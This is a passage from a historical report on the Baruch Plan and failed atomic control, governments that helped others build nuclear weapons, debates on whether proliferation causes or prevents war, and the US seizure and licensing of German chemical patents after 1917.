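Part of the plan depended on the Authority "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope. The consultants wrongly thought this would make the fuel so hard to use in a bomb that countries could safely run power stations on it. In April 1946 the State Department admitted that a country could build a plant to undo the denaturing and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs in one to three years. A country that already had a secret plant might need only months.

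The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages. First it would release enough for other governments to judge the plan. The Acheson committee thought this might save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme, which was probably less than Fuchs and Hall had already saved the Soviet Union. Most of the remaining science would follow when the Authority was set up, then industrial know-how, and finally the design of the bomb. Control of mines, plants and explosives would pass to the Authority in the same order. The committee stressed that the United States did not have to stop making bombs at the outset.

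### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. His speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the control system was working and the punishments were in place. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey all the world's uranium and thorium.

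OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, describes enforcement as Baruch's one major change to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think he made the plan more hawkish in several ways. They call the early survey a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process. But Acheson and Lilienthal had also left giving up the American bombs until last, and Baruch was just blunter about it.

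The argument over the veto drew a lot of attention, though the veto may not have mattered much. Baruch reasoned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate. His critics, including Acheson, replied that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had left himself little room to compromise.

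The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan on 19 June. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months after the treaty took effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The plan lacked strong verification, so the United States would have had to give up its bombs without knowing whether anyone else was building them.

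The Soviet Union later softened its position on inspection slightly, according to David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, warned that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway cautions that neither Stalin nor his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, necessarily thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

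At the end of 1946 the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from going further. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, records that the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and that the talks stopped in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

### Why the talks failed

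There was a good deal of truth in the Soviet complaint that Baruch's plan would preserve an American monopoly. The United States could have kept making bombs for much of the transition while the Soviet Union opened its territory to foreigners. The United States and its allies also dominated the UN, and Skobeltsyn expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice.

American officials had little intention of disarming first. Their army was shrinking, and they wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet forces in Europe. Many also expected the monopoly to last for years. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to one that required serious concessions.

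Inspection would have been a problem even with more goodwill. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have learned where to aim a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have satisfied the United States without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its survival. They also think AI development is harder to monitor from outside than nuclear work, so inspection could be an even greater obstacle for a similar international AI project.

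The strongest explanation for Stalin's rejection of the Baruch Plan is his bomb programme, which had been in its crash phase for ten months when Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given the programme up, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". A memory that old may be unreliable, but the vast resources Stalin committed to the programme support Gromyko's account. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains the refusal partly by how close Stalin was to a bomb, but he was still about three years from building one and ending the American monopoly.

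A fairer American offer in 1946 would therefore probably have failed too. Bohr's offer is less certain to have failed, because it would have reached Stalin before the crash programme began. Still, Bohr's belief that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" relied heavily on Stalin's cooperation.

In 1948, Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why international control had failed, but not the only reason. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that he also blamed the United States for working through the UN instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and for advocating openness while guarding its own secrets.

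### Secrecy, weak support and the experts

Zaidi and Dafoe find that secrecy distorted American policy and fed distrust abroad. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and other scientists disagreed, but secrecy rules made it hard for them to argue their case. Groves also concealed one of the main reasons for his confidence, an effort to buy up the world's uranium. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, when the country had fewer than ten. Truman was visibly shocked to learn the real number in 1947. A government that overestimates its arsenal and its lead is likely to demand too much in return for giving them up.

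Support for international control was broad but shallow. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. Secretary of State Byrnes came to favour co-operation after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations. Support fell sharply in February 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Nunn May had belonged to the ring, so his exposure helped weaken the official attempt to end the American monopoly. By mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and by 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

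The scientists influenced the plan more than what politicians did with it. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and wrote much of their report, but he had no say in the choice of Baruch. Truman, who had met him in October 1945, dismissed him as a "cry-baby scientist". Many of his colleagues spent 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home, which left them less time to examine the international plan.

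Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the talks could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if the Soviet Union had been willing to accept junior status or the two powers had been roughly equal in strength. They don't think better policymaking would have saved the talks.

### Who gives up an advantage first

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. He argued that the United States was asking to see both at once and would then decide "whether we want to continue to play the game".

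Soviet secrecy about uranium was a stronger bargaining advantage than Wallace could have known, because early in the plan Baruch's survey would have revealed the information about Soviet ore that the CIA later lacked.

Gromyko's plan reversed the order: the United States would give up its bombs first, while the Soviet Union kept its secrets. If the treaty then collapsed, the United States could rebuild its small arsenal, because it would still have the plants and the engineers. But it might not know that it needed to until a Soviet bomb was ready. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed the locations of its mines and laboratories to American officers, and it could not have undone that if the treaty collapsed.

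Even small, matched steps can be hard to agree on. The UN had asked its commission to proceed in separate stages, but as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, each stage helps one side more than the other, and the two sides may disagree about how much it is worth. In 1946 many Americans thought they were being asked to give up a monopoly that would last for years, while Stalin expected to catch up.

Each side would have had less to give up in 1944, when the United States had no bombs and Stalin had not yet made building one his priority. But Bohr's proposal would still have eventually required foreign inspectors in Soviet factories. Stalin did offer inspection in November 1946, but he wanted the inspectors to be under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

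## Governments that helped other countries build the bomb

The United Nations talks on atomic energy in the late 1940s produced no agreement, but over the next half-century several governments secretly gave partners of their choosing the means to make a bomb. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig calls this *sensitive nuclear assistance*, meaning a state-sponsored transfer of bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or plants that can produce such material. Enrichment plants do this by raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing plants by separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. The term excludes Fuchs and Hall, who acted without their governments' permission, as well as transfers of ordinary reactors, uranium mining and missiles.

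### Four transfers

In 1958 Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. By 1965 France had built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, supplied a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) dates the first Israeli weapon to 1967. France helped Israel because Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was supporting the rebels France was fighting in Algeria. The United States opposed the project. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a 1963 American intelligence estimate warned that a regional clash could grow into one between the superpowers. By the time American agencies understood how far Israel had progressed, the United States had few ways left to stop it.

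The Soviet Union helped China from 1958 to 1960. After a crisis over Taiwan, Soviet leaders feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland and wanted China to be able to deter one. They "loaned" China key parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a reprocessing plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. They had also promised a prototype bomb but withdrew the offer in June 1959. The next year, as the two governments fell out, the Soviet Union called its engineers home. China finished the work without them and tested a bomb in October 1964.

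China then became a supplier itself. Between about 1981 and 1986 it gave Pakistan enrichment technology, a bomb design and about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working. Both countries regarded India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, as an enemy. Pakistan gave China centrifuge technology in return, as George Michael notes in a review of *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig's 2010 book. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer at the centre of Pakistan's programme, had stolen Dutch designs for them. Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon in 1990, and it tested several in 1998.

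Khan had built a network of suppliers to equip Pakistan, and from 1987 he used it to sell to other countries. Carnegie (2010) lists the deals in its summary of a discussion between Kroenig and David Albright, a specialist on nuclear smuggling. Khan offered Iran 2,000 first-generation centrifuges in 1987, but Iran bought only a few. In the 1990s he sold Libya a plant with 6,000 centrifuges, a factory for making more, and a weapon design. North Korea received centrifuges, parts and drawings. One of his associates approached South Africa, which thought the price was too high. Most of the companies that made parts for the network did not know what the parts were for. The trade ended after American and allied agencies seized a shipload of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya in 2003.

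Accounts differ on how far these last transfers were government policy. Kroenig treats them all as state-sponsored. Albright thinks Pakistan's leaders approved the centrifuge sales to North Korea, but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran. The government denies authorising any of them. Aslam Beg, Pakistan's former army chief, has claimed that the government wanted to limit American influence by strengthening America's enemies. If he is right, some Pakistani officials may have spread the bomb for a reason similar to Hall's.

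### Why a government would arm another

Kroenig rejected the usual explanation that governments made these transfers for money, despite the risk that the weapons could be used to destroy them. In remarks that the Cato Institute published as *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), he argued that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts strong states more than weak ones. For example, a country that could invade Iran loses that option if Iran gets the bomb. Its threats against Iran become less believable, a regional crisis may draw it in, and allies that depend on its protection may start to seek protection from others. A country that could never have invaded Iran avoids these losses and may benefit if a stronger rival has to be more careful.

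Kroenig drew three predictions from this. A government is less likely to help a country over which it can project military power. It is more likely to help a country with which it shares an enemy. And it is less likely to help anyone if it relies on a superpower for security, because superpowers have interests everywhere and press their dependants not to provide such help.

Kroenig (2009) tested these predictions in an earlier paper, also titled *Exporting the Bomb*, with data on possible suppliers and recipients from 1951 to 2000. Possible suppliers were states that had nuclear weapons or had mastered part of the process of making nuclear fuel, and possible recipients were all states without the bomb. Strategic circumstances predicted who helped whom, but the data did not support economic motives as an explanation. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) adds that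 members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has banned such transfers since 1970, were less likely to make them.

France fits the theory best, since it had no plans to invade Israel and had good reason to want Egypt distracted. The Soviet Union fits badly, because it could have sent an army across its long border with China and so, on the first prediction, should have refused to help. It decided that constraining the United States was worth the risk, but changed its mind within two years.

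American policy towards India fits the theory better. *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) describes the contentious debates in Washington after the French and Chinese tests ended the assumption that only three countries could have the bomb. In 1961, the State Department's chief planner, George McGhee, had already suggested that it might be useful for India to test a bomb before China did. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rejected the idea because he opposed any further national nuclear forces.

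Wellerstein (2012), reviewing Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb*, accepts its account of France, where historians can see from the archives who decided what. He is much less sure about Pakistan. Kroenig's model treats each state as one actor with one strategy, but power in Pakistan was so divided that it is hard to say whose strategy counts. The model also compares the wealth of whole countries, although a sum that is trivial to a state can be very tempting to an individual. Michael makes a similar complaint, calling money the "glue" that held Khan's network together. Kroenig responds to awkward cases by saying that his theory is only "probabilistic", but Wellerstein finds it hard to see what that means for any actual decision.

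Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* puts more weight on competition between sellers. When several suppliers want the same customer, the customer can play them off against one another and get more than any of them would have offered alone. Proliferation then slows only if the suppliers form a cartel or a great power blocks the sale. This theory better explains how Khan could find willing companies across several continents, while Kroenig's better explains why a government would give plants away for almost nothing.

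The worldwide monopoly on the bomb had ended in 1949, so none of the four suppliers was trying to break it. China's help to Pakistan did counter a regional monopoly, since India was the only other country in South Asia that had exploded a nuclear device, but French help gave Israel a nuclear monopoly in the Middle East.

### How much the help mattered

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig tested whether countries that received sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He applied a hazard model, which estimates the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened yet, to 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government, he found that recipients were about eight times as likely as other countries to acquire the bomb in any year, an increase of 711 per cent. Among the 18 countries with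 active weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent. The second comparison is fairer because governments that want a bomb are the ones that seek help.

These numbers come from very few cases. Nine countries had acquired the bomb by 2000, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance first. Kroenig reports in a note that the effect is no longer statistically significant if he removes any two of those three. Nine other recipients on his list, including Japan, Brazil and Algeria, had no bomb by 2000, and only one of them, North Korea, has built one since. Kroenig also lists Egypt as a recipient, for French help with reprocessing in 1980, but his discussion of individual countries uses it as an example of a state that failed to build the bomb because nobody would help. Industrial capacity also had a far larger effect than assistance, raising the yearly risk of acquiring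 the bomb about thirtyfold.

The case histories are more convincing than the percentages. Israel went from a small research reactor to a weapon in nine years, while Iraq spent a decade and billions of dollars on several enrichment methods without producing a bomb. But even a good comparison can't show how many years the help saved. China in 1960 had capable physicists and a government willing to spend almost anything, so it would probably have built a bomb some years later without the Soviet parts.

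Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, thinks outside help can achieve very little. His argument is about *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. A drawing may give the dimensions of a centrifuge part but not the reasons the designers chose its metal or how much error they could tolerate. In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), Montgomery found that outside help had not cut development times by much in Iran, Libya and North Korea.

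Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* goes further, arguing that Khan's network slowed its customers down. The centrifuge Khan had stolen was a complicated model with several connected rotors that its European owner had already abandoned, and his plans were incomplete and inaccurate. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to make the design work, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves took two on average. Libya and Iran inherited the same problems and had fewer engineers to solve them. Because all the customers needed the same unusual parts, Western intelligence agencies could also learn from their orders what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and knowledge of the design later helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet virus.

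Montgomery's evidence shows that the network saved its customers little time. It is weaker support for the claim that they would have gone faster alone, because that assumes they could have built the simpler machine, and Libya almost certainly could not. North Korea benefited more, because it chose a better Pakistani design and learned to make the parts itself. Its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not bring that date forward, but the centrifuges have since helped it build a larger arsenal. A lack of tacit knowledge does not usually stop a programme. The CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* concludes that it mostly causes more early failures and higher costs.

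Iran's history supports both sides. Iran still had no bomb when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, 38 years after Khan's first offer. But those plants used machines developed from the ones he sold, and they had brought Iran close enough to a weapon for two governments to go to war over it.

These transfers differed largely in how much help the recipients got from experienced people. French engineers built Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona, and Chinese technicians ran Pakistan's enrichment plant alongside the plant's own staff, while Khan's customers mostly got equipment and drawings.

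### Atoms for Peace

In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology openly but with conditions. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and accepted *safeguards*, the inspections and accounts meant to reveal any diversion to weapons. Eisenhower wanted to show that the atom had uses other than destruction and to win friends in the contest with the Soviet Union. He also hoped that both powers would contribute uranium from their military stocks to an international bank, leaving less for bombs. The bank achieved little, but the speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and inspect it. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had rejected much the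 same bargain in 1946 because they did not believe inspectors could police nationally owned plants.

India used foreign help given for peaceful purposes to build a nuclear explosive. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. Both obtained promises of peaceful use, but neither insisted on international inspection. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant and in May 1974 set off a nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful. The main supplier countries began meeting the following year and agreed to limit exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Kroenig counts India as a country that built the bomb without sensitive assistance, which is correct by his definition but understates how much India relied on foreign help.

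In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Matthew Fuhrmann argues that governments provide civilian nuclear help to strengthen allies, to court the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. In a separate 2009 study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements, he found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed. He argued that reactors and trained staff lower the cost of a bomb, so a government that later faces a military threat is more tempted to build one.

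In Kroenig's data, however, countries that had received help with a research or power reactor were, if anything, slightly less likely to acquire the bomb, perhaps because they had accepted the NPT's bargain of civilian technology in exchange for giving up weapons. The political scientist Nicholas Miller also disputes the link in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that a civilian programme adds technical capacity, but argues that it also attracts foreign scrutiny and makes a country dependent on imported fuel and equipment that suppliers can cut off.

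The two results partly concern different things, because a signed agreement can cover anything from a student exchange to a reactor. It is also hard to tell whether civilian help tempted a government to seek a bomb or the government wanted one already. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements, which will then appear to have caused a programme that was coming anyway. Still, India shows that civilian help can shorten the route to a bomb. Miller and Kroenig add that most recipients never take that route, and that suppliers keep some influence over those who depend on them.

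### Would more nuclear states mean fewer wars?

A supplier that spreads the bomb to restrain its enemy is relying on deterrence. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued from 1981 that deterrence usually works. He reasoned that governments start conventional wars because they expect to win, or at least to survive losing, but attacking a nuclear-armed country carries at least a small risk of losing their largest cities. Leaders don't need to be especially wise to see that danger. In his view, a country needs only enough weapons that a few might survive a surprise attack, so a poor country can deter a rich one. Waltz preferred a slow spread of nuclear weapons to a rapid one or none, because it would give new holders time to learn. He later called the actual pace "glacial".

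Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that nuclear weapons are handled by military organisations rather than governments. Officers tend to think war is likely in the long run, so attacking first seems more reasonable to them. The organisations follow routines, compete for budgets and hide mistakes, so they may fail to ensure that their weapons would survive an attack. Complicated systems also go wrong in ways nobody planned for. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing a fence because he thought it was an intruder. The alarm he raised set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

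Waltz and Sagan disagree partly about what a near miss proves. Waltz thinks decades without nuclear war show that fear makes people careful. Sagan sees luck in the same record, and thinks new nuclear states, which have less money and sometimes military governments, may be less lucky. A civilian government can reduce the organisational risks Sagan describes, but is unlikely to eliminate them.

Statistical studies disagree about whether two nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight each other. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that war between such states was much less likely, but that they took more risks in smaller disputes. Political scientists call this pattern the *stability-instability paradox*. If neither side believes the other will start a nuclear war, both may feel safer fighting below that level. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller pointed out that Rauchhaus's result implied two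 nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, a figure few people could believe. Using different methods, they found that such pairs were neither significantly less likely to go to war nor significantly more prone to smaller clashes.

*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) compares pairs of nuclear-armed states with one another rather than with other pairs of states. Moving from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one was associated with a 950 per cent rise in the probability of a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. If this is right, the kind of secure balance Waltz wanted protects people from nuclear war but exposes them to more conflict of other kinds. But there have only ever been a few dozen possible pairs of nuclear states, and most had nothing to fight about, so any pattern among them, peaceful or violent,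 is uncertain.

The most evidence comes from India and Pakistan. A year after both tested weapons in 1998, Pakistani soldiers crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir, and the fighting killed hundreds on each side. India pushed them out without crossing the dividing line. The two armies faced each other for months in 2001–02 after gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. In 2019 India bombed a site inside Pakistan, its first air strike there since the 1971 war, and Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft in the fighting that followed. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, the sort of error Sagan worries about, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

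In May 2025, India and Pakistan had their worst fighting in decades. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets across Pakistan. Over four days, the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones. India hit Pakistani air bases, including one close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. A ceasefire took hold on 10 May.

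Each of these crises stopped well short of the 1971 war, which split Pakistan in two, and Waltz's supporters can plausibly credit the bomb. But India's strikes have gone deeper since 2016, which suggests that its leaders are learning by experiment how much force they can use. Nuclear weapons on both sides did not remove the incentive to attack or coerce, so South Asia is not stable by this report's definition.

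### What the suppliers gained and lost

France got less than it had hoped for. Algeria became independent in 1962, five years before Israel had a bomb, so the rebellion that had made Nasser France's enemy was over before an Israeli bomb could constrain him. France embargoed arms to Israel in 1967. Israel still has the weapons, and France has no control over them.

Of the governments that helped, the Soviet Union came out worst. It wanted China to be able to deter the United States, but China's bomb could also be used to deter the Soviet Union. Soviet help stopped after about two years, but by then the plants were well under way and Chinese technicians had learned enough to carry on. In 1969 the two countries fought along their border, and Soviet leaders considered attacking China's small nuclear force. China later helped Pakistan build a bomb, and in the 1980s Pakistan was also helping the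 Afghan rebels fight the Soviet army.

China's help to Pakistan worked more or less as intended. India has had to plan for a nuclear-armed neighbour on each side, and China also received centrifuge technology. China had less control over where the bomb design it gave Pakistan ended up. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it handed over a bomb design that included pages in Chinese. By then China had joined the NPT and begun to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. Kroenig attributes this change to China's growing ability to send forces abroad.

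What Pakistan gained is the hardest to judge, because the profits went to Khan and his partners. The state may have received North Korean missile technology in exchange for centrifuges, and the transfers complicated American policy towards three hostile governments. Their exposure in 2003 embarrassed Pakistan when it needed American support. Khan confessed on television the next year, and the government pardoned him but kept him under house arrest.

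## The seizure and licensing of German chemical patents after 1917

In November 1918 the United States began seizing chemical patents from German companies, and from 1919 American firms could obtain licences to use them. France, the Soviet Union and China, by contrast, shared their own technology when they later helped other countries build atomic bombs.

### Why dyes mattered in a war

Before the First World War, six German companies made 75 per cent of the world's dyes, according to LearnChemE, a teaching website for chemical engineers. German firms also received 70 per cent of the American patents granted between 1900 and 1910 for synthetic organic compounds, the carbon-based chemicals that include most modern dyes and drugs. Moser and Voena's *Compulsory Licensing* (2012) describes the "dye famine" that followed when Britain's naval blockade cut off German supplies in 1915. The price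 of indigo rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917, while the growing US Navy needed more of it for uniforms.

Dye factories could also make explosives. A small change in the last step of making sulphur black, a common dye, produces the explosive picric acid. By the end of the 19th century, German dye works had accumulated thousands of tons of an unwanted by-product that they could easily turn into TNT once armies adopted that explosive. Both examples come from *Aims and Purposes of the Chemical Foundation Incorporated* (Palmer and Garvan, 1919), a pamphlet by the two officials who ran the American seizure. Francis Garvan claimed that dye factories had made all of Germany's poison gas and 80 per cent of its explosives. He was campaigning against German industry, which he blamed for starting the war, so his figures call for some caution. But the overlap between dye and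 munitions production was real, and the US Supreme Court later accepted it.

While the United States was still neutral, German agents tried to keep chemicals used to make explosives from the Allies. The newspaper article *More Evidence of Hun Perfidy* reported that in 1915 Hugo Schweitzer organised a company to buy up American carbolic acid and turn it into harmless drugs.

A. Mitchell Palmer, Garvan's predecessor, also accused German firms of cutting prices to ruin American competitors. When an American factory began making oxalic acid in 1903, the German price fell from 6 cents a pound to 4.7. The price rose to 9 cents when the factory closed for some months in 1907, then fell again when it reopened. The American company failed in 1908. A patent licence would not have saved the factory, so Palmer wanted to give American firms more than permission to use German inventions.

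### From seizure to licence

The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 was at first fairly lenient toward German patent owners. The president could license American firms to use enemy patents, but the firms had to pay into a Treasury fund held in trust for the owners, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Farbwerke v. Chemical Foundation*. In March 1918 Congress let the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of enemy property, sell what he held as if he owned it. On 4 November, a week before the armistice, Congress let him seize patents too. The German owners had no say, whereas American aircraft makers had at least negotiated the terms when the government pressed them to pool their patents in 1917.

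Palmer, the Custodian, worked with chemical manufacturers to set up a private corporation, the Chemical Foundation, in February 1919. It bought about 4,500 patents for roughly $250,000. Chemical companies subscribed for its shares, but dividends could not exceed 6 per cent, and five trustees chosen by Palmer controlled the votes. The Foundation had to offer American applicants non-exclusive licences on equal terms, so several firms could use the same patent. The US government could use the patents free of charge. Garvan, who succeeded Palmer as Custodian, signed the patents over to the Foundation while also serving as its unpaid president.

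Moser and Voena count 727 patents that the Foundation licensed to 326 firms between 1919 and 1926. In a later study, Moser and two colleagues count 1,246. On either count, most of the Foundation's patents went unlicensed, and Palmer had presumed that the great majority were worthless.

Palmer wanted to free American firms to make German dyes and to keep out dyes made in Germany. If the Foundation owned the American patent on a dye, it could sue anyone who imported that dye from Germany. Palmer and Garvan reported that American manufacturers thought they could compete after five years without German competition. The plan was therefore to spread the technology deliberately within the United States while creating a new monopoly right against foreigners.

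In July 1922 President Harding ordered the patents returned to the government. The Auckland Star's *German Patents* (1922) reported senators' allegations that rights worth $20 million had been sold for $250,000. The government then sued the Foundation that its own officials had created. The government alleged that American manufacturers had built a monopoly during the war and, to keep it, had tricked officials into selling them the patents cheaply.

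Two lower courts found no conspiracy and no deception. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sales in *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* (1926). It reasoned that Congress could confiscate enemy property without paying for it, so the former owners could not object to the price. Garvan's two jobs did not invalidate the sales either, because he had no financial interest in the Foundation. War gave the government unusual freedom here, whereas it needed an antitrust case to make Bell license its patents in 1956.

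### What American inventors did with the licences

Moser and Voena studied whether licences, which let firms copy existing inventions, also lead people to invent more. They examined 128,953 American patents from 1875 to 1939 in 19 broad classes of chemistry, which the patent office divides into 7,248 narrow subclasses. The Foundation had licensed at least one German patent in 336 of these subclasses. If the licences encouraged invention, American patenting should have risen more after 1918 in those 336 subclasses than in the rest.

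This comparison, which economists call *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the unlicensed fields from the change in the licensed ones. That removes the effect of anything that helped all chemists equally, such as better universities. On this measure, Americans obtained an extra 0.151 patents a year in each licensed subclass, or about 24 per cent of the postwar average of 0.619 American patents a year per subclass. Other versions of the calculation gave different figures, and Moser and Voena settled on an increase of about 20 per cent.

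The increase first became statistically significant for patents granted in 1927 and reached its full size only in 1931. Allowing for the two or three years the patent office took to grant a patent, Moser and Voena put the delay between most of the licences and the increase at six to nine years. From 1933 the increase was above 40 per cent.

Moser and Voena tested whether the wartime absence of German competitors alone could explain the rise by looking at French inventors, who also lagged behind Germany but could not use the American licences. Their patenting in the United States did not rise in the licensed fields.

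American firms tended to license patents in fields where Americans were weak. Americans had obtained 50 per cent of the earlier patents in the licensed subclasses, compared with 85 per cent across all the subclasses where German patents were available. Because the firms chose which patents to license, they might still have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore based a second estimate on how many confiscated patents each subclass contained, a number American firms had not chosen, and found a larger effect of a licence.

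Tariffs are harder to rule out as an explanation. They protected the whole American chemical industry, but they probably helped most where German competition had been strongest, which is also where firms took licences. The French comparison is little help because American tariffs did not protect French producers. The best evidence comes from a separate test on indigo, where all American producers had the same tariff protection and surge in demand. Each additional licence was still associated with about 68 per cent more American patents, although the baseline was only 0.04 patents per subclass a year.

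Patent examiners file many inventions under several subclasses. When Moser and Voena counted each invention only under its primary subclass, the gap between licensed and unlicensed fields fell to 8 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, though the number of licences in a field still had a significant effect. Taken together, the tests make it likely that the licences increased American invention, but it is less certain that the increase was as large as 20 per cent.

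American patents lasted 17 years at the time, so one granted to a German firm in 1912 would have expired in 1929, just as the surge in American invention was beginning. By then, American firms could have used many of these inventions even without the seizure. The licences gave the firms several extra years to learn how to use them.

### What the patents left out

Du Pont, an American explosives company, had started learning to make dyes before the seizure. In 1916 it agreed to buy the secrets of making indigo from Levinstein, a British firm that had acquired a confiscated German plant. Du Pont's first batches still came out green.

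Palmer's agents seized Bayer's American factory as well as its patents, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026), and the Winthrop Chemical Company acquired both the machinery and the patents. But Winthrop could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

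German companies had deliberately withheld some of the missing information. BASF had patented the Haber-Bosch process, which uses nitrogen from the air to make ammonia for fertiliser and explosives. The patent detailed the temperatures, pressures and apparatus but left out how to prepare the catalyst, without which the reaction is far too slow. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. In a 1923 court test, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, could not make a gout drug by following the confiscated patents.

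These patents often disclosed less than a patent is supposed to, and even an honestly written one could not have conveyed everything a German foreman knew. The buyers of Khan's centrifuge drawings later had much the same problem.

According to The Saturday Evening Post, Palmer wrote in 1919 that he valued the dye patents less for the money than for the trained chemists and scientific knowledge behind them. But those chemists worked in Germany, and buying the patents did not bring the chemists to America.

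Soon after the war, Du Pont hired four chemists from Bayer. Prosecutors in Cologne issued warrants for their arrest on charges of betraying commercial secrets, and the Dutch authorities seized a trunk of drawings and documents on its way out of Germany, as a newspaper reported in *Germans Call for Arrest of Chemists Who Fled to America*. One of the chemists denied that he or his colleagues had brought any papers or formulas to America, and said that his contract with Bayer had expired. The seizure of the German patents had given Du Pont legal permission to use them, but it had to turn to German experts for much of the knowledge it needed.

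Du Pont's own patents fit this account. The increase in its patenting associated with its own licences was about four times the increase associated with other firms' licences in the same fields, which suggests that Du Pont learned by making the products. But Moser and Voena caution that it may have chosen licences that matched research it was already planning.

### Whether German firms stopped inventing

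The usual objection to compulsory licensing is that firms will invent less if governments can take their inventions. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) tests this on 79,591 chemical patents that the German patent office granted on applications from 1900 to 1930. It compares fields where the Americans had licensed German patents with fields where they had not.

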